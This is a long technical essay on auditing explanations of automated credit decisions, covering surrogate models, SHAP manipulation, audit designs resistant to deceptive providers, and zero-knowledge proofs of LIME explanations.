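A stand-in that matches 95 per cent of a bank's 100,000 decisions still gives 5,000 people a wrong description of how the bank treated them, and they may all belong to one group. Suppose the bank that requires 50 points from applicants born abroad and 44 from everybody else publishes its scoring formula with a single pass mark of 44. If a fifth of applicants were born abroad, and a quarter of those score at least 44 but less than 50, the published formula is wrong about 5,000 people. It is right about everyone born in the country but only 75 per cent of those born abroad. The applicant with 44 points is one of the 5,000, because the bank rejected her although she meets the published pass mark.

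The overall rate of agreement can also be high because one outcome is common. If a bank approves 95 per cent of applicants, a stand-in that approves everyone agrees with the bank 95 per cent of the time and is wrong about every refusal.

A provider would therefore have to report agreement separately for each group and each outcome. For a group that makes up 2 per cent of applicants, estimating agreement to within 5 points requires about 36,900 random decisions. To be 95 per cent confident of the estimates for twenty groups at once, with the same margin, an auditor needs 1,337 decisions from each. The provider should not choose the groups, because it could pick divisions that spread the errors evenly. If an auditor divides applicants by birthplace, age, sex and district all at once, the groups become as small as the regions of local explanations, and just as hard to check.

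Looking at the exceptions can be much quicker. A random sample of 400 of the bank's decisions would contain about 20 that the stand-in gets wrong. If the errors had nothing to do with birthplace, about four of those 20 people would have been born abroad. If an auditor found that all 20 were born abroad, they would hardly need a larger sample. To check this, the auditor would have to know where the applicants were born.

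The second requirement is a limit on how wrong the stand-in can be. Suppose another bank requires 50 points from everyone and guarantees that its stand-in's score is never more than three points from the real one. Anyone with a stand-in score below 47 will be refused, and anyone with 53 or more will be approved. An applicant with 44 points would know that raising her stand-in score to 53, for example by paying off £4,500 of debt, would secure approval. She couldn't be sure of this if three points were only the average error, because the error in her case could be larger.

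Establishing such a limit for every applicant requires a proof about the model itself, because sampling can miss exceptions. If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen scores and finds none outside the limit, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the limit fails for fewer than one applicant in 1,000. That rate still allows nearly 100 exceptions among 100,000 applicants.

Finally, the provider would have to tell each person whether the stand-in is wrong in her case. The bank can check this by running both models on her data, and anyone told of an error would know to ask for a separate explanation. The notice also has to cover any advice she might take from the stand-in. An applicant born abroad with 40 points fails under both the real pass mark and the published one, so the stand-in correctly predicts her refusal, but it wrongly implies that four more points would be enough for her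 to pass.

Even a stand-in that met all these conditions might not reveal which inputs the model uses, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading imitations showed.

### Average importance

Providers often rank inputs by how much they matter. They usually compute SHAP values for many people and average the absolute values for each input. If the average for birthplace is near zero, it seems that the model could do without it.

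Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this conclusion can be false even when the average is exactly zero. In their main example, a model has two inputs and all the data lie on a ring. The output clearly changes with the first input, yet that input's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. SHAP fills in hidden inputs with values from other cases, which produces combinations that lie off the ring. The model's outputs for those combinations can cancel out the first input's influence. They found suitable outputs with a standard optimisation method, and the same cancellation is possible even on a grid of nine cells, only four of which contain data.

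A lender could do the same with companies and private customers. Suppose half its applicants are companies, a quarter are men and a quarter are women. The model has two inputs, the type of customer and the customer's sex, which is "none" for a company. Men score 60, women 40 and companies 50, and the pass mark is 50, so the lender approves every man and refuses every woman. The model also has outputs for combinations of inputs that cannot occur: 20 for a male company, 80 for a female company and 50 for a private customer whose sex is "none".

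The average score is 50. For a man, revealing his sex first lowers the expected score to 40, because half of the cases that SHAP averages over are male companies. Revealing his sex after his customer type raises the expected score from 50 to 60. The two changes cancel out, so his SHAP value for sex is zero. For a woman, the changes are reversed and also cancel out, and companies get zero too. The ranking therefore puts sex last, with an average importance of zero, and attributes every woman's refusal to her being a private customer.

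An honest lender is unlikely to arrive at these numbers by accident, but a dishonest one can choose them freely because no real applicant ever receives the impossible scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that earlier researchers used such cases to make an unfair model look fair.

Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values. The shuffled table contains male and female companies, and the average for sex rises from zero to five points. They prove that if an input's SHAP value is zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model's output does not depend on that input for any of those combinations, including the real ones.

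The guarantee is weaker when the average is small but not zero. Suppose the model has d inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, and the shuffled average for one input is at most ε. Then some function that ignores this input differs from the model by a mean squared error of less than d²ε over the shuffled data. With 20 inputs and an average of 0.001, this limit is 0.4, which is useless because a constant function can always achieve an error of 0.25 or less. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require an average of no more than 0.000025. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular method for approximating SHAP values, with an extra term for sampling error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to give the common practice of removing inputs this way a sound basis, but they do not recommend either method as a first choice.

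The test can also overstate or understate an input's effect. Shuffling can create customers who could not exist, and a large average may come entirely from them, even if the input makes no difference to real customers. A small average may hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a lender deducts 20 points from the score of the one applicant in a hundred who lives in a certain district, and the rest of its model is a plain sum. The average for that input is only about 0.4 points, but many of those applicants would be refused loans because of the deduction.

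A ranking is much harder to test than a stand-in because it does not predict anyone's result, so no collection of decisions can contradict it. An auditor would have to recompute the ranking to check it, and even a correct ranking could fail to show how the lender treats women.

### The cost of an exact answer

An auditor with the model's parameters could try to prove which inputs matter. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) calculated how hard such proofs are for three types of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. They call a set of inputs sufficient for one person if changing the other inputs never changes that person's output. A set is globally sufficient if this holds for everybody, so those inputs alone determine every decision.

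In the table, "quick" means that the time grows moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

| Task | Weighted sum | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a set for one person | quick | quick | hard |
| Check a set for everybody | hard | quick | hard |
| Find the smallest set for one person | quick | hard | harder still |
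| Find the smallest set for everybody | hard | quick | hard |

Surprisingly, global questions can be easier than local ones, because a single decision can have an enormous number of minimal explanations while the whole model has only one. Suppose a bank refuses anybody who fails at least 10 of 20 criteria, and an applicant fails all 20. Any ten of those failures are enough to explain her refusal, so the bank can choose from 184,756 equally short explanations. If it has to list the inputs that determine its decisions in general, the only correct answer is all 20. Such a global list removes the discretion that Bordt and colleagues criticise in local explanations.

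For a weighted sum, a global claim is harder to check than a local one. An auditor can check a claim about one refused applicant by giving all the unlisted inputs their most favourable values and seeing whether the applicant still fails. Checking a claim about everybody requires searching for a combination of the listed inputs that brings the total close enough to the pass mark for the unlisted inputs to decide the result. This search is hard only if the weights have many digits. If a bank awards small whole numbers of points, a computer can list every total that the inputs can reach.

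Global claims are easier to confirm for trees than for neural networks. An auditor can confirm one about a tree by comparing its end points in pairs, and a tree with 1,000 end points has about 500,000 pairs. A false claim about a neural network is easy to expose once someone finds two cases that match on every listed input but get different outputs. If the claim is true, no known general method gives a proof short enough to check quickly. Software for verifying neural networks can try to search for two such cases, and Bassan and colleagues show that about one search per input would find the smallest global set. Finding the smallest set for a single person could take exponentially many searches.

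These are worst cases, and particular networks may be much easier to check. The definitions also count every combination of inputs, including those that match no real applicant, so a model that uses sex only for companies would still fail a test of whether it ignores sex. Still, the results give a regulator reason to care what type of model a lender uses, because the type affects which of the lender's claims anyone can confirm.

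### Publishing the model itself

If a stand-in agreed with the model everywhere, the bank could use it instead, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg remark, but any disagreement means it is wrong about the model's decision for somebody. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that providers should use models that people can interpret directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining complicated ones. Günther and colleagues quote her warning that explanations added afterwards can be "misleading and often wrong". They also conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple. This supports her argument, because a bank with such a simple model may not need a separate explanation.

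If the bank publishes its model, the applicant can read the model itself and doesn't have to rely on a description that might differ from it. She can work out every counterfactual herself, so the bank no longer chooses which one she sees. Anyone can also read the two pass marks and object to them without collecting any decisions.

Evidence from tabular data suggests that simple models often lose little accuracy. This weakens the most common objection to them, that they predict less well and so lead a bank to refuse more people who would have repaid. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. That comparison concentrated on additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results. Billa and colleagues tested 16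 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes such as repayment, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in choosing one. A bank that finds one simple method inaccurate has therefore not shown that all simple models would be inaccurate on its data.

Other results suggest that the standard simple models do lose some accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable that beat the usual interpretable models on nearly every dataset tested. It matched all the complicated models in the main comparison on two datasets and fell slightly short of two tree-based ones on another. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the final step of a large model for tabular data so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes, with weights that people can inspect.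 The modified model's accuracy over 55 datasets was 82.88 per cent, within 0.2 per cent of a leading model without this feature. If that means 0.2 percentage points, the difference is about 200 extra errors in 100,000 predictions.

But an applicant may not be able to use a model that an expert can inspect. In the second of these designs, a neural network still determines which past cases count as similar, and a bank that published the weights and outcomes would be publishing information about its former borrowers. So some of the evidence that interpretable models are almost as accurate as complicated ones comes from models that would not meet Rudin's aim in a loan office. A bank can find out how much accuracy it would lose by training a simple model and a complicated one on its own data and comparing their errors. A regulator could ask for that comparison before accepting that the bank needs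 a model it cannot publish.

A second objection concerns trade secrets. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect stiff resistance to compulsory publication where models are valuable intellectual property. SCHUFA's history supports this expectation, since its method was a closely guarded business secret, according to Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026). Yet the agency could disclose the 12 criteria of its new score without revealing its records on individuals, which a competitor cannot reconstruct from a formula. Secrecy also does little to protect a simple model if applicants can query it even a few times. The objection is stronger for a lender whose advantage lies in a complicated model that took years to develop.

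Publication might also help people to game the model. Our applicant could borrow £3,000 from her brother to pay off part of her recorded debt, which would raise her score to 50 although she would owe as much as before. She could already learn how to do this from the bank's original letter, however, so the objection applies to useful local explanations as well. The seriousness of the problem depends on the inputs. Ten years of punctual payments are hard to fake, but with a model like the German tree, which would have approved a slightly larger loan than the one it refused, everyone would have a reason to ask for a little more. A lender can respond by verifying what applicants declare or dropping inputs that are easy to manipulate. Fraud detection is different because criminals would study a published rule to get round it, so a provider has good reason to show such a model only to an auditor.

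A provider can also publish one model and use others alongside it. According to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in September that SCHUFA had offered lenders a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Lenders request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also obtain data drawn from a pool of 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score, and that the new one would replace six industry scores by the end of 2028. Even if this is accurate, a mortgage applicant can check every point of her published score and still not know how SCHUFA calculated the one the bank used. Publishing a model makes its provider easier to hold to account only if outsiders can also establish that the published model made the decision, which is a task for cryptographic proofs.

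## What audits with deeper access can certify

Most providers will not publish their models, so an auditor has to examine them on behalf of the people they affect. What the auditor can establish depends on what the provider shares. The provider may share only documents, or it may also share the model's answers to test cases, the model's parameters, the training data and code, and a plan that the provider registered before building the model.

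### Documents

A bank's documents might list the model's inputs, describe how the bank tested the model and name the software that computes the explanations. An auditor can check whether these documents agree with each other and with the letters applicants received. If the list of inputs leaves out time in work, but some letters give a short time in work as the reason for refusal, either the list or those letters are false.

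The auditor cannot tell from documents alone whether the model behaves as described. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, assume that providers avoid outright lies because the penalties can be severe, but point out that a provider can still be vague, for instance by calling any change to a finished model "post-processing". A specific statement is therefore more useful than a long one. If the bank writes that it refuses everyone who scores below 50, a later auditor can test that claim.

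### Answers to test cases

An auditor who can submit cases can test such claims directly. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study how much it helps if the provider returns an explanation with each output. Their auditor tests whether a model is sensitive to one input, such as birthplace, meaning that some two cases that differ only in birthplace get different outputs.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in birthplace. If birthplace changes the outcome for one pair in 100, then 299 pairs (about 600 queries) have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one where it does.

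A single counterfactual query is enough to recover a model's relative weights if the model is a weighted sum and the provider always returns the nearest case with the other outcome. Reaching that case changes each input in proportion to its weight. For the applicant who was six points short of the pass mark, the changes in income, debt and years in work are in the ratio 1 to −2 to 2, matching the bank's weights. An input with a weight of zero would not change.

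The bank with two pass marks in effect uses a single pass mark of 44 and deducts six points from applicants born abroad. Birthplace is 1 for "abroad" and 0 for "in the country". For an applicant born abroad with the same income, debts and years in work, the nearest approved case has about £130 more income, £270 less debt, three more months in work and a birthplace of 0.2. Nobody has a birthplace of 0.2, but the auditor can tell from the change that the bank uses this input.

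The proof relies on such impossible cases. If the bank returned only realistic ones, it could hide a half-point deduction from this auditor, because the nearest realistic case for an applicant six points short would leave her birthplace unchanged. The bank's original letter, which mentioned only £3,000 of debt, would not reveal any deduction, however large.

Anchors help less reliably. Suppose a bank looks only at debt and refuses everyone who owes more than £9,000. For an applicant who owes £12,000, the anchor "everyone who owes £9,100 or more is refused" nearly reveals the cut-off. The anchor "everyone who owes £12,000 or more is refused" is equally true, but an auditor who knows that there is a single cut-off could infer that much from the refusal alone. For a weighted sum of d inputs, Yadav and colleagues prove that their method needs at most on the order of d × log(2C/ε) queries even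 with such unhelpful anchors, where ε is the smallest share of affected pairs that the auditor must detect and C depends on d. An auditor could learn the weights with about as many queries and no explanations.

Typical anchors did better in their experiments. They drew a box of fixed size around each query and gave the auditor up to 30 extra cases from it, all with the same output. On the Adult data, the auditor then needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate the weights at least as accurately. However, a provider with something to hide can choose its anchors and has a reason to choose unhelpful ones.

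For decision trees, the explanation is the list of conditions that led to the output, and the auditor can change one condition to explore another branch. On a tree with 1,158 branching and end points, trained on the Adult data, the auditor found a condition on gender after 10 queries on average, compared with 160 for random testing. Establishing that a tree never uses gender takes more queries because the auditor has to see every path, and a tree of that size has about 580.

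All these reductions in testing depend on the provider giving honest explanations. If the provider gives true outputs but may give false explanations, the auditor has to check the explanations too. Checking an anchor's stated precision to within one percentage point takes 18,445 cases, far more than the 299 pairs needed to test the input directly. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who distrusts the provider not to use anchors.

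A false counterfactual can be easier to expose. Suppose the bank with the six-point deduction left birthplace out of its answer. The auditor could submit a case that falls just short of the suggested one, then resubmit it with a different birthplace. The bank would refuse the applicant born abroad and approve the one born in the country.

If the provider answers every query from a model other than the one it deploys, the auditor can't detect the substitution, however many queries it makes. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries instead.

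### Providers that adapt to the audit

A provider can also answer an auditor truthfully and then change its model. This is a risk in the arrangement that *Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes, in which a company needs a certificate before it deploys a model and the auditor sees the model's outputs for a limited number of cases.

Yan and Zhang (2022) show in *Active Fairness Auditing* why auditing a random sample doesn't protect against later changes to the model. Suppose 800 of a bank's applicants were born abroad, and an auditor queries a random 400 of them and finds that the bank approves 60 per cent. That estimate is probably accurate. But a flexible enough new model could give those 400 people the same answers and refuse the other 400. The group's approval rate would fall to 30 per cent, even though the new model would match every answer the auditor recorded.

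An audit is called manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a chosen margin for every model the provider might switch to that agrees with all the answers the auditor received. To achieve this, the auditor must know what kind of model the provider uses. Suppose the bank has a single cut-off for debt, somewhere between zero and £32,000. Eight queries, each of which halves the remaining range, locate it to within £125. The bank can then move the cut-off only within that range without contradicting an answer, so a group's approval rate can change by no more than the share of its members whose debts fall there.

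In general, the best deterministic strategy picks the query that leaves the least work after the less helpful answer, and stops when all the remaining models agree closely enough. Yan and Zhang prove that no other deterministic strategy needs fewer queries in the worst case, but computing the right query is infeasible for realistic problems, so they also designed a more practical randomized method. For weighted sums and well-behaved populations, the number of queries an auditor needs for the guarantee grows with d × log(1/ε), where ε is now the margin. A random sample needs on the order of 1/ε² queries and does not provide the guarantee.

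The guarantee requires more queries when the model is flexible. If a model could give any pattern of answers, it could approve or reject any applicant the auditor has not queried. The auditor would then need answers for 90 per cent of a group's members to guarantee the group's approval rate to within five percentage points.

Yan and Zhang measure the gap between two groups' approval rates. Their approach can be adapted to other properties that depend only on the model's outputs, which would include how often an anchor fails. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) describes manipulation-proof auditing as an open problem for some properties, such as how well a model protects privacy or whether it uses more data than necessary.

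These methods still assume that the provider answers truthfully during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, drop that assumption. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. In an audit of 400 cases, half from each of two groups, a provider that knows which cases are being audited can hide a difference of one percentage point by changing two answers.

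The auditor's defence is to include some cases, called canaries, for which they already know the real output. Suppose the provider changes m of n answers, and the auditor has k canaries, each with a probability q of looking like any other case. The chance that at least one canary exposes the provider is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

An oblivious audit hides which answers the auditor will check, so a provider that manipulates its answers has to change more of them. The provider and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidate cases. The provider computes an output for each and commits to the results, so that it cannot alter them later. The auditor then reads the outputs for a secret random sample using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading a database entry without the database's owner learning which one was read. The provider therefore has to make the whole candidate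 set look fair, with some margin in case the sample is unfavourable.

Let the real gap between the groups be g and the permitted gap t. If the smaller group has N members among the candidates and n₀ in the sample, the provider will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it changes

(g − t + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n₀)) × N

answers. In an ordinary audit it needs about (g − t) × n₀.

One experiment used records of defendants whom COMPAS had assessed. The model's rate of positive predictions differed by 16.4 percentage points between two racial groups, and the provider wanted to hide half of this gap. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, the provider had to change 39 answers. With 50 canaries and q = 0.8, the auditor would detect the manipulation with probability 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 39/1,389)^50, or 68 per cent. In an oblivious audit with the same sample size and 2,778 candidates, the safety margin in the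 formula was larger than the permitted gap, so Godinot and colleagues assumed that the provider would remove the whole gap. This took 156 changes and raised the chance of detection to 90 per cent.

The formula gives a number of changes large enough for the provider to pass reliably, but a provider willing to accept an even chance of failing could change only 78 answers. The canaries would again catch it 68 per cent of the time, and it would still be worse off than in the ordinary audit, where 39 changes are certain to bring the gap down to the permitted level. The method also does little for small groups. In a dataset where the smaller group made up 8 per cent of the candidates and there was little unfairness to hide, 50 canaries caught the provider less than 3 per cent of the time.

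Such an audit takes little computation. After some preparation, reading one answer took about a millisecond from a small database and 3.6 seconds from an eight-gibibyte one. At a millisecond each, 1,389 answers take about 1.4 seconds. The provider doesn't have to modify its model, but someone must have the power to make it take part.

Canaries may be scarcer. An auditor of the bank could choose all the candidates from past applicants, some of whom have shared their letters. The bank would recognise every name but not know which of its answers the auditor could check against a letter.

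### The model's parameters

An auditor who has the parameters can run the model without the provider's help. The provider can then no longer tailor its answers, although it might hand over the wrong model. The auditor can also compute gradients, rerun LIME and, with the comparison data, recompute SHAP values.

Exact SHAP values are slow to compute for neural networks because the definition covers every combination of known and hidden inputs, about a million for 20 inputs and a billion for 30. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) instead computes upper and lower limits that provably enclose the exact value.

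The SHAP value for debt is a weighted average of how much the expected score changes when the debt becomes known, taken over different sets of already known inputs. The method divides these sets into groups, for example those that include income and those that do not. For each group, it passes ranges of values through the network, layer by layer, to bound the change that any set in the group could produce.

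Suppose learning the debt changes the expected score by between −9 and −5 points when income is hidden, and between −8 and −6 when income is known. These two groups of cases each carry half the weight, so the SHAP value must lie between −8.5 and −5.5. A letter that gave "debt: minus 3" would be provably wrong. Dividing the groups further narrows the range and, given enough time, leaves only the exact value. If the model is a weighted sum, the first step gives the exact value, and a network that behaves like a weighted sum within each group needs no further division.

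Boetius and colleagues tested small networks on a single graphics processor. For the German credit records, with 20 inputs and one layer of eight neurons, exact values typically took 20 seconds. For a dataset of credit card defaults, with 23 inputs and three layers of 64 neurons, they took 133 seconds. The largest tabular problem with exact results had 25 inputs. The method found each value to within 10 per cent of the network's output on datasets with up to 60 inputs, but failed to do so on three, which had 28, 56 and 58 inputs.

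Running time depended less on the size of the network than on the complexity of the function it had learned. In tests on one dataset with 22 inputs, with layers of up to 32,768 neurons, running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters.

A margin of 10 per cent may be too wide to check a letter. For an applicant with 44 points, the margin is 4.4 points either way, so the auditor could not tell whether debt, at minus 8 points, counted for more than income, at minus 6. With a margin of 1 per cent the auditor could tell, and computing the result to that margin took 132 seconds on the credit card data.

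An auditor with deeper access can certify that a bank computed SHAP values correctly for a given model and comparison group. But the bank still chooses the comparison group, and an applicant may not be able to learn from correct SHAP values whether paying off debt would help their application.

### Training data, code and a registered plan

An auditor cannot tell from a model's parameters how the provider arrived at them. Chou and colleagues consider two ways a provider could obtain a model that gives a convenient output for a particular person. It could alter the parameters after training, or train many equally accurate models and keep the one it prefers. Test queries reveal neither, because the resulting model answers them consistently. An auditor who has the training data and code can retrain the model and discover any alterations, but retraining does not expose selection, because the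 chosen model was produced from the disclosed data and code.

To measure how much choosing among models could change decisions, Chou and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on each of four datasets and kept those whose prediction error was within 1 per cent of a reference model's. At least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision for 5 per cent of people in the Adult data and for nearly half of those in the German credit records. When models also had to do about as well on several other measures, including fairness, the figures fell to 3 and 35 per cent. A provider could give a faithful explanation of whichever model it chose.

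With the data and code, the auditor can retrain the model many times and measure how often equally good models give the applicant different predictions.

To detect selection, the auditor also needs a plan, registered before the work begins, that states which models the provider will train and how it will choose between them. Drug trials already require registered plans for their statistical analysis. Chou and colleagues examined 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in fields from credit scoring to forensic DNA analysis. None of the fields required a registered plan, although all required some documentation, and in most of them regulators or courts could ask for tests, data or code.

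They recommend such plans for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court. They consider plans harder to apply to models that providers update constantly, and recommend that these providers keep dated versions so that a dispute about a decision concerns the model that made it.

For a lender, dated versions of the model achieve much of what a registered plan would. If the bank fixed its model before an applicant applied, it cannot have picked that model in order to refuse her, though it could still have picked one that disadvantages people like her. A registered plan might not prevent this either, because the bank could privately test many models and then register a plan that leads to its favourite.

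Registration may be more useful for explanations. A bank could register its explanation method, settings, comparison group and random seed. That would remove much of the discretion that Bordt and colleagues criticised, and an auditor who reran the software and got a different letter could rule out chance as the cause. The registered plan would have to be precise, since a promise to use "a recognised attribution method" would leave the bank almost as much discretion as before.

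### A certificate that one applicant can use

Audit findings also depend on who appoints and pays the auditor. If the bank does, the auditor risks losing a client by reporting a fault. The bank could also hire several auditors and publish only the most favourable report. If each auditor has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing a serious fault, a bank that hires five has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report.

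A regulator could appoint the auditor and recover the cost from all lenders, or require the bank to register every audit before it starts and publish the outcome. A consumer organisation would have less reason to please the bank, but the bank does not have to give it access. Oblivious audits and inspections of parameters or code therefore depend on an authority that can compel the bank to cooperate.

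A useful certificate might cover refusals of personal loans by version 12 of the bank's lending model between March and August 2026. It might state that the auditor recomputed 299 randomly chosen letters, got the same result every time, and is therefore 95 per cent confident that more than 99 in 100 letters are genuine. An announcement that independent experts had audited the model would not help the applicant.

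The applicant needs the version number because a certificate for version 12 does not cover a refusal by version 13, so her letter must also state which version refused her. She needs to know the population because results for personal loans may not hold for mortgages, and results can be good for applicants overall but poor for those born abroad. The certificate must also name the property, because a genuine letter can be unfaithful, and equal approval rates for two groups do not show that the bank was right about her.

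If an audit certifies that just under one in 100 refusal letters may give false reasons, a bank that sent 50,000 refusals could have sent almost 500 false letters. A bank that invents reasons only in awkward cases would send those letters to people with strong complaints, so the certificate should reassure these applicants less than others.

The certificate should expire when the bank changes the model, the explanation software or the comparison data. It also needs a fixed end date even if none of these changes, because the share of applicants for whom an explanation fails depends on who applies.

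If an auditor proves that the bank approves everyone within certain ranges of income, debt and time in work, or proves any other claim for every case, the result applies to the applicant with no allowance for error. For other claims, an auditor who already has the model and the comparison data could check the applicant's letter individually. If the letter gave SHAP values for a network like the one trained on credit card defaults, the check would take a little over two minutes of computing.

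## What cryptographic proofs can establish about an explanation

An auditor who recomputes the explanation in a bank's letter has to see the model, and the applicant has to trust the auditor. Cryptographic proofs let the bank convince the applicant directly while keeping its model secret. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the first system to do this for explanations. They were responding to Bordt and colleagues' argument that explanations fail when the parties' interests conflict. The bank uses a cryptographic commitment to fix its model in advance and a zero-knowledge proof to show that it computed the explanation correctly from that model.

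### Fixing a model without revealing it

A commitment is a short string that the bank computes from its model's parameters and random digits, and publishes. Nobody can learn the parameters from the string (hiding), and the bank cannot find other parameters that fit it (binding). If the bank publishes the string in January and refuses the applicant in March, it cannot later pretend that a model built in April made the decision.

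This works only if every applicant relies on the same commitment. A bank with two commitments could judge some applicants with a harsh model and others with a lenient one, and prove true statements about both. If the bank sent each applicant a commitment privately, nobody would notice. A public register that allowed only one dated commitment per loan product at a time would prevent this.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The bank might prove that the committed model refuses a person with an income of £30,000, debts of £12,000 and four years in work. A proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest bank can always produce a proof that passes, and sound, meaning that a bank has almost no chance of producing a passing proof of a false statement.

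*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes how modern systems prove that a calculation was done correctly. Software first rewrites the calculation as a series of additions and multiplications. The bank records the result of every step, encodes the record as a polynomial and commits to it. If every step is correct, the polynomial satisfies a known equation at every point, but a single wrong step makes the equation fail almost everywhere. Checking a few random points is therefore enough to expose an error. If a false record satisfied the equation at a million of 10⁷⁵ possible points, a check at one random point would miss the error once in 10⁶⁹ attempts.

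The bank can derive the test points from its own earlier messages with a hash function, so the applicant does not have to choose them. The function scrambles data unpredictably, so the bank cannot steer the result. Anyone can then check the finished proof at any time.

### How the bank proves a LIME explanation

In ExpProof, the bank commits to its model's parameters and to a secret random number before anyone applies. The model's general structure, such as the number of layers in a neural network, is public. The bank either publishes its settings for LIME or commits to them as well.

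The applicant sends her data and a random number. The bank adds its own number to hers and feeds the sum into a hash function, whose output determines the variants of her data on which LIME will run the model. Neither side can steer the choice of variants, because the bank fixed its number first and the applicant did not know it when she picked hers. The bank therefore cannot rerun the software until it gets a convenient explanation. It could do so by repeatedly asking her for new numbers, so she should send only one.

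Next, the bank runs the model on the applicant and on all the variants, and proves that every output came from the committed parameters. Because the same proof covers the refusal and the explanation, the bank cannot decide with one model and explain another, which is the trick Le Merrer and Trédan described.

The bank then has to show that it fitted LIME's weighted sum correctly. ExpProof uses a version of LIME that minimizes the fitting error plus a penalty on the size of the weights (LASSO). Finding the best weights takes many steps, and proving every step would be slow. Checking a solution is much easier, so the bank solves the problem outside the proof and proves only that its solution is close to optimal.

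A case with a single weight w shows how. Suppose the cost to minimize is ½(w − 3)² + |w|, and the bank reports w = 2, which costs 2.5. To show that no other weight costs less, the bank supplies a second number v between −1 and 1. For any such v, the cost can never fall below

−3v − ½v².

With v = −1, this lower limit is 2.5, which equals the objective value of the bank's answer, so no weight can do better. Checking this took only a few multiplications, without any search.

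The duality gap is the difference between a solution's objective value and the lower limit on that value. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the bank has to round. ExpProof therefore accepts any solution whose gap is below a published tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the bank in this example could report any weight between about 1.86 and 2.14. A loose tolerance could let the bank reverse the order of two inputs with similar weights.

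Finally, the bank proves that the inputs it names have the largest weights. The applicant receives the decision, the explanation and the proof.

Yadav and colleagues derive ExpProof's security from that of the proof software it uses. ExpProof's type of commitment requires a setup in which somebody generates a secret number and must then destroy it, since anyone who kept it could forge proofs. A large quantum computer could also break the commitment, which matters if a dispute reaches court years later. Scaramuzza and colleagues look for five properties in a proof system, including a setup without such a secret and resistance to quantum computers.

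### Fidelity and cost

Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on the Adult data, the German credit records and a dataset of credit card defaults, which have between 14 and 23 inputs. Their neural networks each had two layers of 16 neurons and fewer than 1,000 parameters, and their random forests had five or six trees. Rounding the networks' parameters to four decimal places reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent.

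Yadav and colleagues compared four versions of LIME. Each version drew variants of the input from either a normal or a uniform distribution, and either gave closer variants more weight or weighted them all equally. To measure fidelity, they took 1,000 random points near each of 50 people and counted how often the explanation and the model made the same prediction. The four versions did about equally well, although the normal distribution had a slight advantage on the credit card data. Yadav and colleagues favour the normal distribution with equal weights, which avoids having to prove the distance calculations.

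If an applicant is far from the model's cut-off, the model may refuse all her variants too, which leaves LIME with no difference to explain. BorderLIME moves away from her in several random directions, in small steps, until the model's decision changes. It then runs LIME at the nearest point where this happens. Its explanations were at least as faithful as LIME's, but the bank also has to prove that it ran the search correctly.

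The table gives the average costs with the bell curve, equal weights and 300 variants per person, on a server with 64 processors.

| Method and model | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, neural network | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| BorderLIME, neural network | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| LIME, random forest | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
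| BorderLIME, random forest | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

For all four versions of ordinary LIME on neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to verify, and was no larger than 13 KB. Using 5,000 variants instead of 300 improved fidelity, but would require a bank to prove far more outputs.

At 1.17 minutes each, proofs for 50,000 refusals would occupy one such server for about 41 days. The bank could instead produce a proof only when an applicant asks for one, because the commitment already fixes the model. If one refused applicant in a hundred asked, the proofs would take less than ten hours. Scaramuzza and colleagues likewise conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to audits on demand.

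### What the applicant knows when the proof passes

A valid proof establishes that the explanation is genuine. It covers the procedure "actually applied", which the Court of Justice of the European Union requires an agency to describe. A single applicant can check the proof without seeing the letters sent to other applicants.

Unlike the audits of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, the proof does not test whether the explanation is faithful. The bank can prove that it fitted LIME's straight line correctly even if the line describes the model badly.

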